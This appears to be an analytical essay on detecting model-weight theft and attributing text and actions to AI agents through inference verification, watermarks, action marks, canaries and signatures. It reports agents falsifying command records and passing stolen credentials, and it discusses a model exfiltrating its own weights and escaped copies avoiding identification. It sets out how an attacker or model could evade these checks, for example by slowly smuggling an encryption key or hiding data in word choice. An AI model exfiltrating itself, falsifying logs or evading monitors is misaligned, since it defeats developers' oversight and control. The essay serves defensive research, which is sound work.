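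The result depends heavily on how much text the server sends out. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by Rinberg about joint work with several colleagues, gives a rough guess that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. At 2 bytes per token, that is 500 billion tokens. A commenter suggested 1 to 10 terabytes a day for a single data centre and the same range for the size of a large model, so the ratio of daily output to model size stays much the same.

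A thief can also compress the weights so heavily that the model runs badly, then repair the damage later with further training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to about a sixteenth of its size, and after retraining, its score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The table applies the same compression to the example.

| Tokens the thief can use per day | Compression | At 10 hidden bits per token | At 0.05 hidden bits per token |
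|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 800 days | 160,000 days |
| 1 billion | 16 times | 50 days | 10,000 days |
| 500 billion | None | 1.6 days | 320 days |
| 500 billion | 16 times | 2.4 hours | 20 days |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because sixteenfold compression may not work on every model. When Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold and retrained it on much less text, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. They suggest that a Llama model with 70 billion weights might compress 160 times, but they measured only how closely its restored weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked.

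The thief is also limited to traffic the accomplice can read. Redwood Research argues that faking a large share of a company's traffic for long would be difficult, and that real customers might notice if their replies got worse. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the thief has 200,000 fake accounts that each receive ten pages a day, or about a billion words a day in total. Agents have made that volume much easier to reach. Rinberg's post estimates that a team of about 20 AI safety researchers using agents generates 0.7 gigabytes of output a day. At 2 bytes per token, three such teams would generate about a billion tokens a day.

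A longer theft gives the company's other defences more time to detect it. If they have a 0.1% chance of detecting it each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a thief who needs 160,000 days almost never succeeds, but one who needs 800 days succeeds 45% of the time, and one who needs 320 days succeeds 73% of the time. So at very high traffic, slowing the thief down isn't enough, and the company needs the running test to catch him. On the larger ordinary Qwen model, that test would limit a careful thief to about 0.01 bits per token, so the theft would take 1,600 days at 500 billion tokens a day without compression, but on the two mixture-of-experts models the test would have added almost no protection.

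### Ways around the check

This check works only if the logs are accurate and the attacker doesn't control the verification server. An outside thief might have trouble taking over both that server and the one that answers customers. A model trying to copy itself out could find this easier if the company also uses it to maintain the verification server or the logging system. The company can reduce this risk by cutting the verification server off from almost all network access, since it doesn't have to answer customers.

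*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes a version for two parties who don't trust each other's hardware. All traffic from one side's computers passes through a device belonging to the other side, which records a cryptographic commitment to it. The owner of the computers must then show that randomly chosen outputs are what a permitted computation would have produced. The scheme is meant to enforce agreements about how computers may be used for AI, but the same idea could let an outsider check a developer that had reason to hide a theft.

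An agent with a developer's access could also upload the weights directly, and every reply to customers would still pass verification. A thief who can copy an encrypted backup of the weights only has to smuggle out the key, which might be 256 bits long. At 0.01 hidden bits per token, that takes 25,600 tokens, or about 50 long replies. The running test rarely or never caught attacks that slow within 250 replies, so the key would probably be gone before any alarm. Because verification relies on the weights being large, it offers little protection for small secrets.

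Upload limits cover some of these other routes, because they apply to everything sent through the capped connection. Anthropic has already introduced them. Rinberg's post suggests making them stricter by compressing replies before they leave the server and unpacking them outside. In tests on chatbot conversations, compression reduced text to about a tenth of its size. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day could then cap uploads at about 100 gigabytes a day, and stealing a terabyte of weights over that connection would take at least ten days instead of one.

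Finally, the check misses any message hidden in the model's own choice of words, as it does when agents collude. A model could in principle send out its weights this way, but it can't recite them from memory. It would have to use a tool to read trillions of bits from the weights file, piece by piece, and write them out in disguised form. Recomputing those replies would find nothing wrong, since the data would be in the prompt. But the same logs would show an agent repeatedly reading the weights file, so ordinary access controls are a much better defence.

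### What a watermark would show

Watermark detection would usually miss weights that a thief hides in a reply by changing only a few tokens. If the thief changes 2% of the tokens and the watermark uses a window of three tokens, about 92% of the signal survives, and a z score of 6 falls only to about 5.5. The detector would correctly attribute the reply to the company's model but would not show that it carried stolen data.

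A thief who hid more data in each reply would be easier to detect. If the stolen data determined most of the word choices, it would displace the watermark, and long replies from that server would no longer test as watermarked. A company could check for this with little compute and without rerunning the model. But OpenAI's textGrain leaves part of the word choice to ordinary randomness, and a thief could use that part without weakening the watermark. These conclusions are inferred from how the schemes work, since none of these studies tested watermarks against weight smuggling.

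Inference verification requires the prompt, the seed and the weights, so unlike a watermark, it can't help with a suspicious email from an unknown source. A company can run both on the same server, but the verification server would then also need the watermark key, giving a thief one more place to steal it from.

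## Marks and identities for systems of many agents

To tell apart agents that share one model, a company could give each agent or customer account its own watermark key and record who holds each key. The server would identify who sent each request, and the sampler would choose words using that sender's key. To trace a text, the company would test it against every key and attribute it to the holder of the best-matching key if the score was high enough.

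Giving each agent its own watermark key only works if the server can tell the agents apart. If a hundred agents log in with the same credential, they all get the same key, and the watermark can't show which of them wrote a text.

### How much text a million keys need

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested twelve watermarking methods, nine for text and three for images. They gave a separate key to each of up to 16 "entities", which stood for accounts or organisations and used the same model and prompts. With every method, someone who held all the keys identified the right entity for at least 96% of the outputs, none of which had been edited.

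The false positive rate in these tests was 1% per key. If the keys are independent, a text that none of the 16 entities wrote would match at least one key about 15% of the time. With a million keys, it would match about 10,000 of them.

To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, a company with a million keys can allow each key a false positive rate of only one in 100 million. In the green-list scheme, that takes a z score of about 5.61. If half the vocabulary is green and 60% of a text's T tokens are green, z is 0.2√T, so

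T = (5.61 / 0.2)² ≈ 790

That is roughly 600 words. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of keys, including about 1,200, one for each agent in the OpenAI incident.

| Keys to test | False positive rate allowed per key | Tokens needed at 60% green | Tokens needed at 53% green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 136 | 1,500 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 120,000 | 460 | 5,150 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 790 | 8,750 |
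| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1,120 | 12,500 |

At these lengths, a typical marked text just reaches the threshold, so the company would miss about half of marked texts. To catch 95% of them with a million keys, it would need texts of about 1,300 tokens when 60% of the tokens are green.

Having a thousand times as many keys increases the text needed by only about 40%. The bigger problem is that misbehaving agents often write short messages. Other evidence can reduce the text needed by shortening the list of suspects. If the company knows from server records that only 100 agents were running when a message appeared, it can test just those agents' keys and needs about 350 tokens.

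The calculation also assumes that every key works as intended. Dao and colleagues found that some keys flag ordinary text too often, and a company that issues a million keys will almost certainly issue some with this fault.

Separate keys also make it harder to tell whether the company's model wrote a text at all. A test at the 1% level needs 136 tokens with a shared key and almost six times as many with a million separate keys. The company could put a shared mark and an individual mark in the same text, but both would draw on the same limited freedom in word choice, so each would be weaker.

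### Finding where one agent stops and another begins

A document may contain passages from several agents, which a single test of the whole text would blur together. Nian and colleagues call their solution implicit execution tracing:

1. While an agent writes, its key slightly changes the model's token probabilities in a pattern that no other agent shares.
2. An auditor scores every token of the finished text against every agent's key and averages the scores over 64 tokens at a time.
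3. At each point, the auditor notes which key fits best and how far ahead it is of the next best. A lasting change in that lead suggests that another agent has taken over.
4. The auditor divides the text at those points and assigns each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

In tests with teams of four to six agents, all running the same small Llama model, this method assigned over 94% of tokens to the right agent. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders made little difference. But a simple classifier that used only the agents' vocabulary got 80% to 84% of tokens right. The marks therefore improved accuracy modestly over vocabulary alone, and might help more with agents that do the same job and write alike.

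Knowing who wrote each passage also did not reliably show which agent was at fault. In another test, a language model read transcripts of failed tasks and tried to name the agent responsible. It was right 54% of the time when the transcripts included the agents' names and 5% of the time when they did not. When the researchers used the marks to recover the missing names, accuracy rose only to 26%.

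An agent that copies another agent's paragraph word for word also copies its mark, so the auditor would name the original writer even if the second agent decided to send the paragraph. A one-line order such as "GO" would change a 64-token average too little to be detected.

### Marking actions instead of words

Much of what agents write never reaches an investigator as text. An agent may write a sentence about saving a post on travel, but the program that runs it may record only "bookmark". Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, therefore put the mark in the choice of action:

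1. Before each step, the agent lists the actions it might take and gives each a probability.
2. A program picks one of them with random numbers that it derives from a secret key and the logged situation. Each action keeps its overall probability, but the pick also encodes part of an identification number.
3. An investigator with the key and the log repeats the calculation and recovers the number.

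In the simplest case, "search" and "open file" each have a probability of 50%. The key determines which action stands for 0 and which for 1, and the program picks the one that matches the next bit. Each bit combines several digits of the identification number, so the investigator can work out the whole number even if some steps are missing from the log.

On simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 89.3% of the time with the mark and 89.5% without it. A cruder mark that simply favoured certain actions lowered success to 78.8%. The mark carried about 1.2 bits per step in household tasks and about five bits per task when agents used online tools. Distinguishing a million agents takes 20 bits, and eight more keep the false positive rate below 1%. An investigator would therefore need a log of about 24 household steps or six tool-use tasks.

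The log also has to be accurate. When Huang and colleagues reworded the agent's observations without changing their meaning, only 17% of the marked steps yielded the right bits. The agent has to give honest probabilities too. If it gives one action a probability of 100%, the program has no choice to make and the step carries no mark.

*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a reseller can edit the log before anyone checks it. Deleting records ruins a mark that depends on their position, and rewording them ruins one that depends on their content. TRACE therefore uses two marks. One is in the choice of action and applies Aaronson's sampling rule to actions instead of words. Its random numbers depend on the key and the previous action, so deleting a record disturbs only the next choice. The other is in whether one or two records follow each action, which the key and the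 position determine. The extra record repeats information the agent already has. Rewording the records doesn't change how many there are.

In tests on tool-use tasks, the action mark's z score fell from 11.3 to 4.1 when the reseller deleted 70% of the observations, which was still detectable. The count mark's z score stayed at 14.3 no matter how much of the log the reseller reworded, whereas AgentMark failed under rewording alone. The action and count marks failed only when the reseller deleted at least half the observations and also replaced most of the recorded actions.

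One log of a household task was enough to identify the agent 85% to 94% of the time, at a 1% false positive rate. The tool-use tasks offered only about 1.4 real choices each, so identifying the agent reliably took ten logs. TRACE didn't noticeably reduce the agents' success, though it added 11 or 12 records to each household log.

An honest developer could use TRACE against a dishonest reseller, which covers one form of laundering. But the checker also needs a trustworthy list of the actions available at each step, and the reseller can avoid the mark entirely by rerunning the task on another model.

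### Planting a signal for the agent to read

Chocron and colleagues propose searching logs for a signal that the investigator plants, which they call a canary. The simplest canary is a unique reference code. The search found every code in their test conversations, but an operator can defeat the search by having another model reword everything before the agent's model sees it.

For operators who try to hide, Chocron and colleagues use a combination of ordinary features:

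1. The investigator makes a list of features that could naturally occur in the conversation, such as an angry tone or a habit of asking two questions at once.
2. The investigator secretly picks a few of them at random and writes messages that have them. Choosing five from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations.
3. The investigator notes when the agent read the messages and sends the AI company the chosen features and a narrow time window.
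4. The company looks for sessions in that window with enough of the features and returns a ranked list.

With five features and a threshold of three, the search found 96% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If an operator had every message reworded, the search still found 83%. But if the operator knew the full list of features and had each one replaced, it found only 19%. Detection held up much better for web pages, at 94%, because they repeat the same information in many places.

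A false positive rate of 1.5% is too high for a busy service, because if 10,000 sessions were active in the window, about 150 innocent ones would match. With nine features and a threshold of six, the search found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2%, or about 20 of the 10,000 sessions. If a second round with new features were independent of the first, fewer than one innocent session should match both, but the investigator would miss the right session more than a third of the time.

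Aremu and colleagues' results show that watermarks can identify an account when each account has its own key. Chocron and colleagues' objection that watermarks can't do this holds when accounts share a key.

Canaries might have helped Hugging Face. It could have planted a code in a file the intruders were likely to open and sent the code to several AI companies, even without knowing whose agents the intruders were. OpenAI would have found the code only if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

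### A complete record as the standard

Any watermark test can be wrong, so it helps to define the right answer. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) defines it with a ledger, a permanent record of every prompt a model received and every response it gave. A text belongs to the company if it is close enough to a response in the ledger and that response meets a stated rule. The detector misses a watermark when it fails to flag a text that belongs to the company under this definition, and it makes a false match when it flags a text that doesn't.

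Song and Shahabi exclude responses that the prompt made very likely, because a user can ask a model to copy anything. Someone could have it repeat a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page would then be in the ledger. An agent could also frame a rival company by having that company's model repeat an extortion letter word for word. A simple search of the company's log would find the letter, but a watermark test probably wouldn't flag it, because copying leaves the sampler almost no choice of words.

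Song and Shahabi treat the ledger as an ideal and think companies have good reasons not to keep one. Leaked records could expose private conversations, data protection law makes storage burdensome, and companies promise some business customers that they won't keep their data. A watermark replaces the ledger with a short key but produces more errors.

### Agent identifiers and signed messages

Gao and colleagues cite *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), a policy proposal that calls for giving agents identifiers and recording their activity. A digital signature can tie an identifier to a particular message. An issuer gives the agent's software a private key, publishes the matching public key, and records who is responsible for the agent. The software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the whole message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the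 check fails if someone has changed a single character of the message.

A signature works on one word as well as on a long report, so it suits the short orders that agents send each other. But it is separate from the text, so anyone who passes the message on can leave it off. Gao and colleagues point out that a reseller would do this. A service can respond by refusing unsigned requests, though a public wiki that welcomes anonymous edits probably wouldn't.

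The reliability of a signature also depends on who can read the private key. OpenAI's agents passed stolen credentials to one another, and they could do the same with signing keys. A separate program would prevent this by signing each message with the identity of the run that sent it, as long as the agents couldn't get into that program.

### Who has to cooperate

| Method | What it identifies | What the agent must do | Who else must cooperate |
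|---|---|---|---|
| Separate watermark keys | An agent or account | Leave its text largely unaltered | Whoever runs the model |
| Implicit execution tracing | The agent behind each passage | Leave its text largely unaltered | Every operator whose agents contributed |
| AgentMark | An agent, from its log | State its probabilities honestly | The operator, by keeping accurate logs |
| TRACE | A developer's agent, from an edited log | State its probabilities honestly | The developer, but not the reseller |
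| Canaries | An account | Read the planted content | The AI company, but not the operator |
| Ledger | A company, or an account if recorded | Nothing | The AI company |
| Signed messages | The holder of a signing key | Sign, unless separate software does it | The issuer, and recipients who check |

An escaped copy is its own operator, so it can refuse any measure in the last two columns that an operator would have to carry out. Signed identities could still hinder it. If web hosts and payment services accepted only agents with a valid signature, the copy would have to steal an identity or persuade a person to lend it one. Canaries would work only if the copy sent some of its work to a company's model.

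### What separate keys reveal about customers

Giving every account its own key could let a company or government track people who have done nothing wrong. Aremu and colleagues describe an authority that gets the detectors and the register of keys for one investigation. If it keeps them and the keys don't change, it can identify the same accounts in any text it finds later. A civil servant who used a chatbot to polish an anonymous complaint might be identifiable years afterwards. The company's logs could reveal this too, but the authority would have to ask the company again.

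Outsiders may be able to tell which entity wrote a text without having the keys. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from 16 entities with separate green-list keys, then tested it on new texts. It identified the right entity 11% of the time when trained on 100 labelled texts per entity, and 73% when trained on up to 4,000. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. When all 16 entities shared a key or had no watermark, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so the classifier had been relying on the watermarks and not on some other difference between the texts.

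This would be hard to use on most people or most rogue agents. The German wiki had about five posts for each name agents gave themselves, far short of 4,000. The tests also used a mark that depends on only one preceding token and changes the model's probabilities, which should make it relatively easy to learn. Aremu and colleagues expect schemes that preserve the probabilities to reveal less, but they haven't tested this.

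A classifier for a single target found all 100 of the target's texts and wrongly flagged 3.2% of other texts. At that error rate, if the target wrote one in every 1,000 anonymous posts, the classifier would wrongly flag about 32 posts for each one it correctly flagged.

Companies can limit the risk by assigning one key to a large group of customers, changing keys regularly, and restricting who can use the detectors. Changing keys helps only if the observer can't link each new key to the one it replaced. The EU's Code of Practice already has rules on the purpose of detection services, access to them, and how long they keep data. Aremu and colleagues want such rules to cover account tracing too.

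A company could also avoid most of the privacy problem by using individual keys only for its own internal agents. The public could still check whether a text carried the company's mark without learning which agent wrote it.

### What marking does to an agent's behaviour

Lasso Security reported changes in tool use and refusals even with SynthID-Text in the setting meant to leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Lasso tested six models, and the effect depended on the model and the key. On some models, the mark changed behaviour more than a change of temperature did. An average score can hide these changes, because it stays the same if the mark turns five right tool calls into wrong ones and five wrong calls into right ones.

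Anthropic says its version has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's output, and 404 Media quotes the company as having seen no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. Both companies have an interest in what they report, since Lasso sells AI security products and Anthropic would prefer to find no problems. Both could still be right, because changing a word can leave an essay just as readable but make a command delete the wrong file.

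A mark can also preserve probabilities on average and still change behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a certain malicious instruction 95% of the time, and the first word of its answer decides whether it refuses. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the few tokens before the answer determine that word. Those tokens may be the same in every conversation, because they are only formatting. If so, one key in 20 would make the model comply every time, and the rest would make it refuse every time. The average refusal rate over all keys is still 95%, but each agent has only one key. The effect should be weaker in SynthID-Text, because it first draws its candidates at random.

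If this is what happened in Lasso's tests, separate keys would make the problem harder to manage. A company with one key can test its agents' refusals before release and pick another key if they get worse. If each of a million accounts had its own key, 50,000 customers in this example would have an agent that always complied, and the company couldn't run full safety tests on every key. It could choose from a few hundred tested keys and let many customers share each one, which would also protect their privacy.

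### One company or several

Inside one company, good logs make individual marks mostly redundant. The server can save everything a model writes, along with the identity of the run, before the agent can alter it. Some agents in the OpenAI incident falsified records of their commands, but a copy on a server they couldn't reach would still have preserved what the model wrote. If an agent's message later turned up on a wiki, the company could search for it in these records.

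Marks could still help check those records. If the log names one agent and the watermark matches another, either someone has altered the log or one agent has copied the other. This works only if the company keeps the watermark keys away from the system that stores the logs. Marks could also trace text from customers whose data the company has promised not to keep, but those customers would object most to being traced.

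Marks are more useful between companies, where nobody has all the logs. Suppose agents from three companies write a report together, and an engineer later finds a dangerous instruction in it. Each company could test the passage with its own keys and answer yes or no without sharing its logs. Signatures would give a more certain answer, but only if the report had kept them. A canary would not help if the agents had already finished, because it only works on an agent that is still reading.

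Many companies' agents would leave no mark to find. According to GeekWire, only 82 of the roughly 190 organisations that signed the EU's Code signed its section on marking, although these include the largest AI companies. A company might also prefer not to learn, or not to admit, that its own agent wrote the passage. An independent body could hold copies of the keys and run the tests instead. But if it held a key for every customer account, it could trace the customers of every participating company, so it would be safer to give it only the keys for the companies' internal agents.
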